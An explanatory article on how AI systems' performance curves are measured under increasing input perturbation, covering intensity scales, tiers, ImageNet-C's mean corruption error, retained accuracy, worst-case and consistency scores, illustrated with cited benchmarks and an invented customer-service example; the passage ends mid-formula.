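# Performance curves under increasing perturbation, and reliability thresholds for different levels of risk

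## What a performance curve under perturbation shows

A performance curve under perturbation plots how an AI system's success rate changes as an evaluator disturbs its inputs or working conditions by increasing amounts. Evaluators mostly test on clean material, such as well-formed questions, complete instructions and working tools, but real users mistype, leave out details or paste in outdated policy documents. The curve helps people judge how much disturbance a system that scores well on clean tests can take before they should stop using it for a given job.

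A model's clean score, meaning its score on unaltered tasks, is a poor guide to how well it performs when the tasks are altered. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models as agents that worked through long tasks with software tools. On 25 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, two of the models, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max, had the same clean score of 64.0. The researchers then altered one source of information at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier steps or the tool descriptions. They removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or inserted something false, for a total of twelve altered versions of each task. Hunyuan-3-High's score dropped to 54.1 and Qwen3.8-Max's to 36.4. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 300 altered runs per model all reuse the same small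 set of 25 tasks. Still, a buyer who had seen only the clean scores would have had no reason to prefer either model.

That comparison has two points per model, clean and altered. It shows that performance fell, but not how much alteration was needed to lower it, because it includes no other levels of alteration.

### From a perturbation to a curve

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input or to working conditions, usually one that should leave the right answer unchanged. If a typing error turns 15 apples into 51, a system that answers for 51 has made no mistake, and the lower score reflects damage to the question. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, therefore kept their simulated typing errors away from numerals. With other perturbations, changes in meaning are harder to prevent. In one of their tests, a language model compressed each question,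 as some dictation software does, and accuracy fell by 24.1% relative to the clean questions, averaged over six benchmarks. The fall was 14.9% when they counted only the items that a second language model judged to have kept their meaning. A good part of the original drop therefore probably came from questions whose meaning had changed.

Some perturbations change how an agent should reach the answer without changing the answer itself. Xu and colleagues deleted a company's trading multiple from an agent's notes on an acquisition. The correct answer was still $5,871.6 million, but the agent now had to ask the user for the multiple before it could calculate anything.

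Intensity is how large a perturbation is on a stated scale, such as the share of words that contain a typing error. Evaluators usually test only a few ordered steps on this scale, called perturbation tiers. Tier 0 is the unperturbed case, and a system's performance there is its baseline. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made three tiers for French test questions: the original, a version with typing errors or missing accents in about 5% of the words, and a version with about 10%. They halved both percentages for missing apostrophes, because fewer French words contain one. The questions are the same in every tier, and the 10% version keeps every edit of the 5% version and adds more, so any difference between tiers comes from the extra edits.

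A performance curve plots performance against intensity for one system and one kind of perturbation. Published curves vary in shape. Hu and colleagues increased typing errors in steps from 6% of the words to all of them. Accuracy stayed flat up to roughly 12% and then declined, dropping 30 to 40 percentage points on a set of school arithmetic problems once every word contained an error. Yu and colleagues stopped at 10% of the words, where their six models lost between 0.63 and 1.79 points. On a curve like Hu and colleagues', all three French tiers would fall in the flat part, and someone with results from only those tiers might conclude that the whole curve is flat.

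Performance does not always stay flat at low error rates either. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted performance at typing-error rates of 0, 10, 40 and 70%. At 10%, the Qwen models' scores on a reading test had already fallen from just over 50 to about 45. These models were mostly smaller than the ones Yu and colleagues used, and the scores are averages over several languages, which may explain some of the difference. But the same models' scores barely changed at 10% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so a curve for typing errors on one task is weak evidence about their effect on another.

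### Two systems that answer customers

The systems and figures in this example are invented. Two systems, A and B, answer customer requests by text. An evaluator puts 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 typing errors into every 100 characters, sends each system 200 requests at each error rate and counts the correct answers.

| Tier | Typing errors per 100 characters | System A, % right | System B, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
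| 0 | 0 | 96 | 92 |
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 92 |
| 2 | 2 | 93 | 91 |
| 3 | 4 | 88 | 90 |
| 4 | 8 | 74 | 85 |
| 5 | 16 | 51 | 70 |

System A starts at 96% correct on 200 requests and loses only three points over the first two tiers. It then falls faster, to 88% with four errors per 100 characters, 74% with eight, and 51% at the last tier. System B starts lower, at 92%, and stays nearly level up to four errors, then falls to 85% at tier 4 and 70% at tier 5. The two curves cross between two and four errors, and from the first tier to the last, A loses 45 points compared with 22 for B.

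How steep a curve looks depends partly on whether the horizontal axis shows tiers or error counts. The number of errors doubles with each tier from tier 1 onwards, so the last step adds eight errors, while the first adds one. A's biggest drop between neighbouring tiers is the last, at 23 points, but A loses more per added error between four and eight errors (3.5 points) than between eight and sixteen (2.9 points).

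Whether A or B is the better system depends, among other things, on the operating profile, which is the share of real use that falls at each intensity. Given the same table, a company whose customers type carefully could want a different system from one whose customers write from a moving bus.

### Accuracy, robustness, consistency and reliability

Four terms appear in almost every discussion of such curves, and people often use them interchangeably. One is accuracy, which is how often a system is right under stated conditions. In the table, it is the height of the curve at a given tier. In the test by Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate model on the clean office tasks, with a score of 88.0.

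Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when conditions change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had little robustness on those tasks, where its score fell to 47.0. Kimi-K3 was the most robust of the ten models, with the smallest relative loss, from 40.0 to 39.0, but its final score was still lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. *The Difference Between Robustness, Reliability, and Safety*, an essay from the AI Research Center, similarly notes that a model may withstand spelling errors and still produce the same false answer.

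Consistency is how often a system gives the same result when it is given the same task again, in the same or different words, whether or not that result is right. Hu and colleagues ran identical unperturbed questions through their models twice, with deliberate randomness turned off, and 7.5% of the answers still flipped. Flips from wrong to right can offset flips from right to wrong, so two runs may have the same accuracy but different answers to many questions. This limits how closely a curve can be read. System A's drop from 96% to 95% is a difference of two requests out of 200, a smaller share than the answers that flipped in Hu and colleagues' test without any perturbation.

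Sources differ on whether rewording a task tests consistency or robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reserves "consistency" for repeated runs of the identical task and classes rewording, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", under robustness. The label matters less than whether the evaluator compares the answers with one another, which measures consistency, or compares accuracy before and after the rewording, which measures robustness.

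Reliability is the broadest of the four. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a definition from a technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. A system is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure" over a set period and in stated conditions. A performance curve includes neither a requirement nor a period of time. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a working outline for a possible standard, gives an example of why this matters. A company builds a product on a language model that it rents from a supplier, and it always uses the newest version. Newer versions do the job better, but an update occasionally changes the output format so that the rest of the product can't use it, and the product fails until someone rewrites the prompts. A curve showing performance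 under typing errors, measured before the update, would not have revealed this problem.

The standards bodies have not settled how these terms relate. In a draft standard on testing neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025) cites a quality model that makes robustness one part of reliability. The 2024 outline, from the same joint committee, states that a reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is robust, or even correct. Rabanser and colleagues use reliability as the umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. NIST's wording has a clear advantage for anyone who has to decide whether to use a system, because somebody has to write down the requirement before the phrase "as required" can be applied.

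### Required level and breaking point

Once someone has written down the requirement, the word "threshold" becomes confusing because people use it for both the required performance, such as 90%, and the level of perturbation at which performance falls to that requirement, such as four errors per 100 characters. Both uses may be correct.

The 90% is a required level, the lowest success rate acceptable for a given use. It is a value on the vertical axis, and evaluators can set it before running any tests. Four errors is a breaking point, the intensity on the horizontal axis at which a curve first meets a stated criterion of failure. A breaking point is specific to a particular system and kind of perturbation.

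Reading a breaking point off a curve requires a criterion for failure. If failure means dropping below 90%, system A breaks between two errors per 100 characters, where it gets 93% right, and four, where it gets 88%. If failure means dropping below 70%, it breaks between eight and sixteen errors. An evaluator might instead define failure as a loss of more than ten points from the baseline. For system A, that means scoring below 86%, which happens between four and eight errors. Further testing of system A would not show which criterion is right.

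The required level of performance has to depend on how the system is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, since a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. In customer service, a wrong answer about opening hours causes a wasted trip, while a wrongly issued refund pays out money. Evaluators can group uses into risk tiers by how much harm a failure can do (some laws have risk classes of their own) and set a required level for each tier. When failure is defined as falling below a tier's required level, the breaking point is a reliability threshold. A single system can therefore have several reliability thresholds for typing errors alone, perhaps a low one for refunds and a much higher one for opening hours.

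NIST says human judgment should decide both the metrics and their precise threshold values. The 2025 ISO/IEC draft, which may still change, is stricter about timing. It would have developers describe the expected perturbations and their intensity at the start of a project. They would also set and justify thresholds then or, failing that, during development, in light of a baseline measurement. Validation against those thresholds comes afterwards. This order guards against choosing a threshold to fit the results. Otherwise, someone who has seen system A's curve and wants to use the system on requests with four errors per 100 characters could set the required level at 88%.

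## How perturbation intensity is measured and divided into tiers

The meaning of a breaking point depends on how the evaluator measured perturbation intensity. Typing errors are fairly easy to measure because anyone can count them. It is harder to measure how foggy a photograph is, how far a paraphrase has moved from the original sentence, or how uncooperative a simulated patient is.

### Four kinds of scale

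Some evaluators measure intensity by the physical or numerical setting that produces the change, such as the radius of a blur. In *DISTRACT* (2026), a test on degraded video, the five tiers of random noise have settings of 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 1.5. Such settings are precise and easy to reproduce, but noise and blur settings have no common unit.

Intensity can be measured as the distance between the original input and the changed one. In principle this works for any perturbation, because it doesn't depend on how the change was made. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, measured most changes to school arithmetic problems by character similarity. Similarity is 2M/T, where M is the number of characters that match between the two texts and T is their combined length, and intensity is one minus similarity. For example,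 the request "refund my order" has 15 characters. If a customer types "refnud", 14 characters still match, so the similarity is 28/30 and the intensity is about 0.07. If the customer leaves out the "n" instead, the intensity is 1 − 28/29, or about 0.03. Both are single typing errors, but the first has about twice the intensity of the second.

Image researchers have several ways to measure how far a perturbed image is from the original. PSNR compares pixel values and falls as the damage grows. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from each image, and it rises as those features differ more.

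Evaluators can also count the changes, as in the example of systems A and B, or weight each kind of change and add up the weights, as *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) does. Where no number seems to fit, they use ordered categories. For example, *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) ranks a patient who is "reluctant" to share facts below one who is "withholding" them.

For any scale, readers need to know whether a higher tier is really a stronger change, whether the steps between tiers are equal, and whether tier 3 of one perturbation is comparable to tier 3 of another. Many published scales fail on at least one of these points.

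### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C became the model for many later image tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by damaging the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. They used 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
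- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test. (Image researchers usually say "severity" for intensity and "level" for tier.)

To sum up a system's results on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined the corruption error:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

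Here E₁ to E₅ are the system's error rates at the five levels, and A₁ to A₅ are those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the reference. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. The division corrects for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. The two versions can rank networks differently. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, clearly better than AlexNet's 100%, but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer errors on damaged images mainly because it made fewer errors on all images, and its error rate rose slightly more from its clean-image baseline than AlexNet's did.

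Adding up the error rates across tiers discards the shape of the curve. Suppose we apply the formula to the two customer-service systems, with B replacing AlexNet as the baseline. From tier 1 to tier 5, A's error rates are 5, 7, 12, 26 and 49%, a total of 99. B's are 8, 9, 10, 15 and 30%, a total of 72. A's corruption error is 99/72, or about 138%, so A looks worse. But A makes fewer errors than B at tiers 1 and 2, and almost half of A's total comes from tier 5, which a given company's customers may never reach.

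The sum also gives every level the same weight, although mild damage may be much more common than severe damage. *RobustCLEVR* (2023), a test of models that pick out the objects in a scene, replaced an even spread of intensities with one that favoured mild cases. This changed both the models' scores and how the models compared with one another.

An mCE score also depends on the reference model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied the same formula to models that answer questions about images, but on one of its two question sets it divided by the errors of Gemma-3-12B. An mCE of 75% on that set is therefore hardly comparable to 75% on ImageNet-C.

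### Whether a higher tier is a stronger change

People's judgments mostly agree with the order of the levels. *DistortBench* (2026) reports that average human quality ratings for 10,125 distorted pictures from an earlier collection fell from 4.08 at level 1 to 2.01 at level 5. For 3 of the 25 types of distortion, however, the average rating rose at some point as the level increased.

ImageNet-C has similar faults. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied ImageNet-C's corruptions and some later additions to everyday photographs and measured how much each level changed the image. For changes in colour saturation, the LPIPS distance was 0.112 at level 1, 0.187 at level 2 and only 0.083 at level 3. For elastic stretching, it fell from 0.511 at level 2 to 0.207 at level 3. A performance curve for either corruption could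 therefore turn upwards in the middle just because the damage got smaller.

A model's performance may not fall steadily even when the images get steadily worse. Saxena and colleagues tested nine models on MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture. Low-level frosted-glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, more than the same blur did at the middle or high level.

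The order of the tiers has to come from something other than the performance of the systems under test. If evaluators sorted the tiers by how much each one lowers accuracy, the curve would fall by construction and could not show whether more damage leads to more errors. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that looks for missing people in aerial photographs, has a sound procedure for ordering tiers. It pairs each corruption with a measurable property of the image that must move in one direction from level 1 to level 3, and checks this on the same 20 photographs every time. It also scales blur and streak lengths to the size of the frame, since a ten-pixel blur degrades a small picture much more than a large one.

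### Step size and the shape of the curve

The steps between tiers are often unequal. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), impulse noise replaces 3, 6, 9, 17 and 27% of the pixels at its five levels, so the last step is more than three times the first. In *DISTRACT*, the last step in noise, from 0.45 to 1.5, is about thirteen times the step from 0.12 to 0.20. If performance drops sharply at the last tier of such a scale, the cause could be a weakness in the model that appears at that level or just the larger increase in noise.

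For systems A and B, the table divides the points lost at each step by the number of typing errors added per 100 characters.

| Step | Errors added | A: points lost | A: points per added error | B: points lost | B: points per added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Tier 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Tier 2 to 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tier 3 to 4 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.3 |
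| Tier 4 to 5 | 8 | 23 | 2.9 | 15 | 1.9 |

Where A's curve is steepest depends on whether it is plotted by tier or by number of errors, while B's is steepest at the last step on both plots. Someone who looked at only one plot of A might report that it collapses at the last tier, if the plot was by tier, or that its steepest decline ends after eight errors, if the plot was by errors. With 200 requests per tier, A's smaller loss per error at the last step could be chance.

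Each system's success rate at each tested tier stays the same when the scale changes, and the curves still cross between two and four errors. The slopes, the areas under the curves and any values read off between tested tiers do change. For example, if straight lines join the points, the curves cross at 3.0 errors on the plot by errors. On the plot by tier, they cross halfway between tiers 2 and 3, which corresponds to about 2.8 errors if the doubling continues between tiers.

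Steps that are equal on one measure can be unequal on another. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2025) reports that equal steps in a physical setting did not generally produce equal steps in LPIPS distance. Distances can also level off as the perturbation increases. In *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025), PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all dropped steeply after a little blurring and then hardly moved as the blur increased. If an evaluator used one of them as the horizontal axis, most of the blurred images would sit close together at one end.

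Doubling the number of errors from one tier to the next, as in the example, is reasonable when the budget allows only a few tiers and real error rates vary widely. The plot should then mark the actual error counts on the axis.

### Whether tier 3 means the same for every perturbation

Different perturbations at the same level usually don't distort an image by the same amount. In Becker and colleagues' measurements, Gaussian noise at level 1 had an LPIPS distance of 0.329, more than JPEG compression at level 3 (0.286). The comparison also depends on the distance measure. At level 3, fog distorted images more than Gaussian noise by PSNR (12.3 decibels against 15.8, where lower is worse) but much less by LPIPS (0.311 against 0.513). Even for the same perturbation, two widely used programs for "Gaussian blur" apply different amounts at the same level.

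Some researchers have tried to match the strengths of different corruptions in advance. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) tested models that estimate motion and depth from video. It used 20 corruptions at one intensity each, adjusting each until the SSIM reached a target. The target was about 0.7 for most corruptions but 0.2 for the noises, because SSIM reacts more to noise than to blur and equal values would not have looked equally bad. A small study with human viewers confirmed these choices. The need for two targets is good evidence that SSIM alone cannot put noise and blur on a common scale.

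Newer distances do better. *JLD* (2026) compares several of them with human quality ratings for 125 combinations of distortion and level. If a given distance always meant the same damage, all 125 points would lie close to one falling curve. On a straight-line fit, a version of LPIPS had an error of 0.70 rating points, and of more than a full point for three kinds of colour distortion. The paper's own measure, also called JLD, had an error of 0.38. That is a real improvement, though its inventors ran the test, and it still understated the damage from blocks of false colour by 0.72 points.

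Even a perfect match in appearance would not ensure that perturbations were equally difficult for models, which don't process images as people do. In Saxena and colleagues' test, a strong reduction in brightness lowered the score by only 1.6 points, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. For this reason, Becker and colleagues treat their distances as descriptions of the image, not predictions of how difficult it will be for a model.

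Any claim that one type of perturbation has a special effect therefore needs to account for differences in strength. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares corruptions with mild everyday changes to an image. On images that the models got right when clean, the everyday changes produced errors 2.03% of the time, compared with 6.45% for corruptions at level 2 and 13.71% at level 4. The everyday changes and the corruptions differed in both strength and type, so the paper rightly does not attribute its results to type alone. It seems safest to compare tier numbers only within one perturbation, and to compare different perturbations by measured strength or by how often each strength occurs in real use.

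### MedDialBench and graded patient behaviour

All these difficulties are greater when the tiers are categories. Luo and colleagues had five language models act as doctors and question a patient played by another language model. The patient could be difficult in five ways, each with a cooperative baseline and two graded levels above it. Each of the five models worked through 85 medical cases under 17 combinations of behaviour, for a total of 7,225 conversations. The table gives the average change from the baseline rate of correct diagnoses, 78.8%, for each behaviour alone.

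| Behaviour | Moderate level | Change, points | Extreme level | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | occasional contradiction | −3.1 | fabricating | −22.4 |
| Understanding of own illness | partial understanding | −5.9 | complete denial | −10.3 |
| Disclosure | reluctant | −2.8 | withholding | −9.9 |
| Attitude | impatient | −6.6 | dominant | −8.2 |
| Expression | vague | +0.7 | incoherent | +2.4 |

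Fabricated symptoms lowered accuracy by far the most and were the only behaviour that lowered it significantly for all five models. Poor expression did not measurably lower accuracy, possibly because incoherent patients talked at length and revealed slightly more of the relevant facts.

Luo and colleagues describe the result for logic as a threshold effect because the drop in performance at the extreme level was 7.3 times the drop at the moderate one. For understanding, the ratio was only 1.8. But two levels are not enough to establish a threshold, because nobody has measured how far "occasional contradiction" is from "fabricating". If that step is much larger than the step from partial understanding to complete denial, a steady decline would produce the same figures. More levels in between would help if someone could say how far apart they were.

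On a scale that adds up changes, two combinations of behaviours with the same total weight could differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which changes they contain. If two behaviours harmed accuracy independently, the expected accuracy under both would be the product of their separate accuracies divided by the baseline. For fabricating (56.5%) and withholding (68.9%), that gives about 49%, but the models reached only 40.2%. For withholding combined with a dominant attitude, they scored 67.3%, somewhat above the expected 62%.

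### Requested and measured intensity

An evaluator who requests a level 3 perturbation may get a different level, especially from a language model, which may reword a sentence less than instructed. Golsefid therefore separates requested from measured severity. A text requested at level 3 counts as level 2 if its measured severity falls in the level 2 range, and the performance curves use the measured level. Without this correction, a generator that changes the text too little at the upper tiers would make every system look more robust than it is. The ranges differ between types of perturbation, so a level 3 rewording and a level 3 addition of padding may change the text by different amounts.

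Categories need a similar check. Before the main test, Luo and colleagues tried four language models in the role of the patient and checked them for nine behaviours that the script required. Claude Opus 4.5 showed all nine and GPT-5.1 showed two. If GPT-5.1 had played the patient, the "extreme" tier would have been quite mild, and the doctors would have seemed to handle difficult patients better than they did. In a sample from the main test, a second model judged that the patient showed the required behaviour in 94.3% of the 70 conversations that called for it.

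Such a check shows that a behaviour was present, but not that it was equally strong in every case. In one of two cases with the same label, the fabricating patient first denied vomiting and overstated how long an attack had lasted. In the other, the patient, who was also in denial, invented a headache and a sore neck that pointed towards meningitis.

### Whether the right answer survives

A stronger perturbation is more likely to change the right answer, but its size is a poor guide to whether it has. Adding "don't" to the front of "cancel my order" reverses the request and has an intensity of 0.17 on Golsefid's character scale. Adding a harmless remark of the same length as the request has an intensity of 0.33. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that blur or a change of lighting can likewise alter an image's pixel values a lot without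 changing the object it shows.

Evaluators therefore check the answer separately. Golsefid required every number in an arithmetic problem to stay the same. For most types of change, a language model also checked that the new text still implied the old one, and one judged whether any added material was irrelevant. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed all the checks. Since language models did much of the checking, some faulty problems may have passed, and Golsefid recommends comparing a sample with human judgments.

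The evaluator of systems A and B needs a check of this kind for order numbers. If typing errors were spread evenly across all characters, a five-digit order number would stay intact about 95% of the time at tier 1 (0.99⁵) but only about 42% of the time at tier 5 (0.84⁵). Many replies counted as failures at tier 5 would then be correct replies about the wrong order. Protecting the digits from errors, as Hu and colleagues did, avoids this.

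Evaluators score object detection software by comparing the box it draws around each object in an image with a stored box. Elastic stretching moves the object but not the stored box, so Becker and colleagues warn that a detector can lose points for drawing its box in the right place. *AegisBench* avoids corruptions that move anything in the image, except for a ripple effect for flooded scenes, which shifts the image by at most about 1.4 pixels in a frame 4,000 pixels wide.

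Mirror images and inverted colours are harder to judge because they can change the correct answer. Saxena and colleagues found that turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1, but they scored the answers against the original key. A red car is no longer red after its colours are inverted, and a person on the left appears on the right after a left-right flip. Some of the lost points may therefore come from answers that were correct for the altered picture. Finding out how many would require checking the questions one by one.

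The highest levels of a perturbation scale may remove the information needed to answer. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) shows a film review in which garbled and masked words soon remove most of the evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film. A wrong guess about such a review reveals little about the model. An evaluator can drop the tier, as *SwordBench* does, or ask people whether they can still answer.

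A patient who hides facts is a different case, because the facts exist and might still be found. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, a patient with haemophilia concealed the bruising, the swollen joints and the family history. The doctors diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction, which was a correct reading of what they had heard. It still makes sense to count this as a failure if a doctor could have uncovered the facts by asking. If no question could have revealed them, the fair answer would have been that there was not enough information for a diagnosis.

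Golsefid built one group of problems so that refusal is the right answer. Its five levels are missing information, fabricated evidence, a value that nobody can know yet, an invented entity and an impossible premise. These levels are different kinds of problem, not steps in intensity. Their order still affects the results, because Golsefid's overall curve combines these problems with the graded ones. The curve falls steeply at level 5, where the impossible premises are. If impossible premises had been level 1, much of that fall would have come at the start.

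## What is scored at each tier

An evaluator also has to choose what to plot on the vertical axis of a performance curve. Options include the share of correct answers, the share of baseline performance that remains, the worst result across versions of each task, how often the answers agree, and how often several runs of a task all succeed. The same runs can produce very different curves depending on this choice.

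### Mean accuracy

Mean accuracy is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts:

Acc = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The percentages for systems A and B are mean accuracies. Multiplying one minus the mean by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures, if real use resembles the test.

The first step is to decide what counts as a success. Two models had a clean score of 64.0 on the office tasks of Xu and colleagues. That score is an average of partial credit, so a model could have earned it by finishing 64% of the tasks or by getting about two thirds of the way through all of them. A company that needs 90% of its tasks done can't compare that requirement with such a score. The same ten models also worked on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across ordinary software applications, where each attempt either succeeded or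 failed, so those scores are success rates.

The definition of failure can also change how far apart two systems seem. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent 90 risky prompts to four language models 100 times each and had every response labelled. When only harmful responses counted as failures, Gemma 3N failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. When responses that failed to refuse counted too, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of about 11. When incoherent responses were also counted, Gemma 3N stayed at 19.5% but GPT-OSS-20B rose to 7.8%, which lowered the ratio to 2.5. Broadwater converts the last pair of rates into about 19,500 and 7,800 failures per 100,000 queries, but those numbers would apply only to a service whose users all sent prompts like those in the test.

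Mistakes in the answer key lower the whole curve, including the baseline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk. Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, and their agents were clearly more accurate on those than on the full set.

A mean over several kinds of perturbation can hide which one reduces performance most. On Toolathlon, Xu and colleagues found that removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any of their other eleven perturbations. An average that includes this perturbation would mislead a company whose customers always fill in a complete form.

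### Accuracy retained from the baseline

Retained accuracy is a system's accuracy at a tier divided by its baseline accuracy. At tier 3, system A retains 88/96, or 92%, and system B retains 90/92, or 98%. At tier 5, system A retains 53% and system B retains 76%. Dividing by the baseline removes differences in starting ability, which helps when comparing how much a perturbation degrades each system's performance.

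The share of its baseline score that a system retains under perturbation is not much help in judging whether the system is good enough. A system that falls from 50% to 49% retains 98% of its baseline but still fails about half of its tasks. In the office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained slightly less of its clean score than Kimi-K3 (95.6% against 97.5%) but scored more than twice as high under perturbation.

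A drop in score can be measured in points or as a share of the baseline, and the two measures can rank benchmarks differently. Averaged over the ten models, scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the office tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. The drop was larger in points on the office tasks (15.3 against 6.6) but larger as a share of the baseline on Toolathlon (26.4% against 21.8%). Xu and colleagues use the share because a model with a low clean score has few points to lose and would otherwise look robust. That seems right for comparing models, but the number of extra failures users will see depends on the drop in points.

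The ratio is also unstable when the baseline is low. On the office tasks, Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5% of its clean score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1%. On Toolathlon, Hunyuan-3-High lost more than Qwen3.8-Max (48.1% against 40.8%), but its clean score of 16.0 came from four successes in 25 tasks, each attempted once. With one more clean success, its loss would have been 59%, and with one fewer it would have been 31%, which is smaller than Qwen3.8-Max's. The Toolathlon result is therefore too weak to show whether Hunyuan-3-High's advantage on the office tasks extends to other work.

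Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1:

R = min(Acc at the tier / Acc at baseline, 1)

The cap keeps every score between 0 and 1, but it hides improvements. The incoherent patients in the medical test raised the rate of correct diagnoses by 2.4 points, yet this perturbation would score 1, the same as one with no effect. Random variation can also lower a score below 1 but can't raise it above 1, so a system that a perturbation doesn't affect will score slightly below 1 on average.

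Neither the ratio nor the mean measures how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) a success takes. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High's successful attempts used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation, and that the model achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens. Median token use hardly changed, so a few very long attempts caused most of the increase. A company that pays by the token would want a second curve for cost.

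Accuracy also doesn't record whether the agent noticed that something was wrong. An agent that stops and reports a problem gets the same zero as one that delivers a confident wrong answer. Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task whose clean version it had solved. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it into later work.

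### The worst version of each task

An evaluator can usually make many versions of a task at the same tier. Four typing errors per 100 characters, for instance, can fall in many different places in a request. A worst-case score counts a task as a success only if the system gets every version right:

Worst case = the share of tasks with no failure on any version

Suppose a system gets 90% of tasks right under each of two wordings, but fails on different tasks each time. Its mean accuracy is 90% and its worst-case score is 80%.

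Some evaluators instead report the lowest accuracy on the whole test under any one wording, which would be 90% here. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) reports it as the bottom of an accuracy range. It tested nine open models from 2024 on the same questions with ten wordings of the instructions, with the answer options in different orders, and with five random seeds. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, Llama-3.1 405B scored between 70.5 and 75.3% depending on the order of the options, and the smaller Llama-3.1 70B scored between 63.7 and 69.9%. If each model had been scored on a single, freely chosen order, the gap between them could have been as small as 0.6 points or as large as 11.6.

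The minimum depends heavily on which versions the evaluator includes. One of the ten instructions told the model to reply with only one letter, which sharply lowered every model's accuracy. The lowest score for Llama-3.1 70B was 54.8% with that instruction, while the lowest score in any of the tests without it was 63.6%. The instruction probably discouraged the models from working through a question before answering, so it may have changed the task as well as the wording. Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their main analysis to avoid exaggerating the effect. That is reasonable for describing typical variation, but a company whose users want one-letter answers would need the lower figure.

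Adding versions can lower a worst-case score but never raise it. If an evaluator tries three versions of each task at tier 1 and ten at tier 4, the curve will tend to fall even if the extra typing errors don't hurt performance. The number of versions therefore has to be the same at every tier and for every system.

### Agreement between answers

For each question, *SCORE* calculates the share of all answer pairs that match. The consistency rate is the average of this share over all questions. Ten answers make 45 pairs. If seven of the answers are C and three are F, 21 pairs match on C and 3 on F, so the rate for that question is 24/45, or 53%.

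A system that always gives the same wrong answer would score 100% on consistency. Over five runs of MMLU-Pro with different random seeds, 92.5% of Qwen2-7B's pairs of answers matched, the highest rate of the nine models, but only 44.6% of its answers were right. Llama-3.1 405B was less consistent, at 83.3%, but was right 72.7% of the time.

The rate also depends on what the evaluator varies. For Qwen2-7B it was 92.5% with different seeds, 65.9% with the options in a different order and 49.1% with different instructions. A report that calls a model "consistent" is therefore incomplete unless it names what was varied.

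Llama-3.1 8B scored between 44.1% and 46.2% on each of its five runs with different seeds, but only 54.4% of its pairs of answers to the same question matched.

Rabanser and colleagues compare outcomes instead of answers. For each task they take p, the share of runs that succeed, and calculate

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

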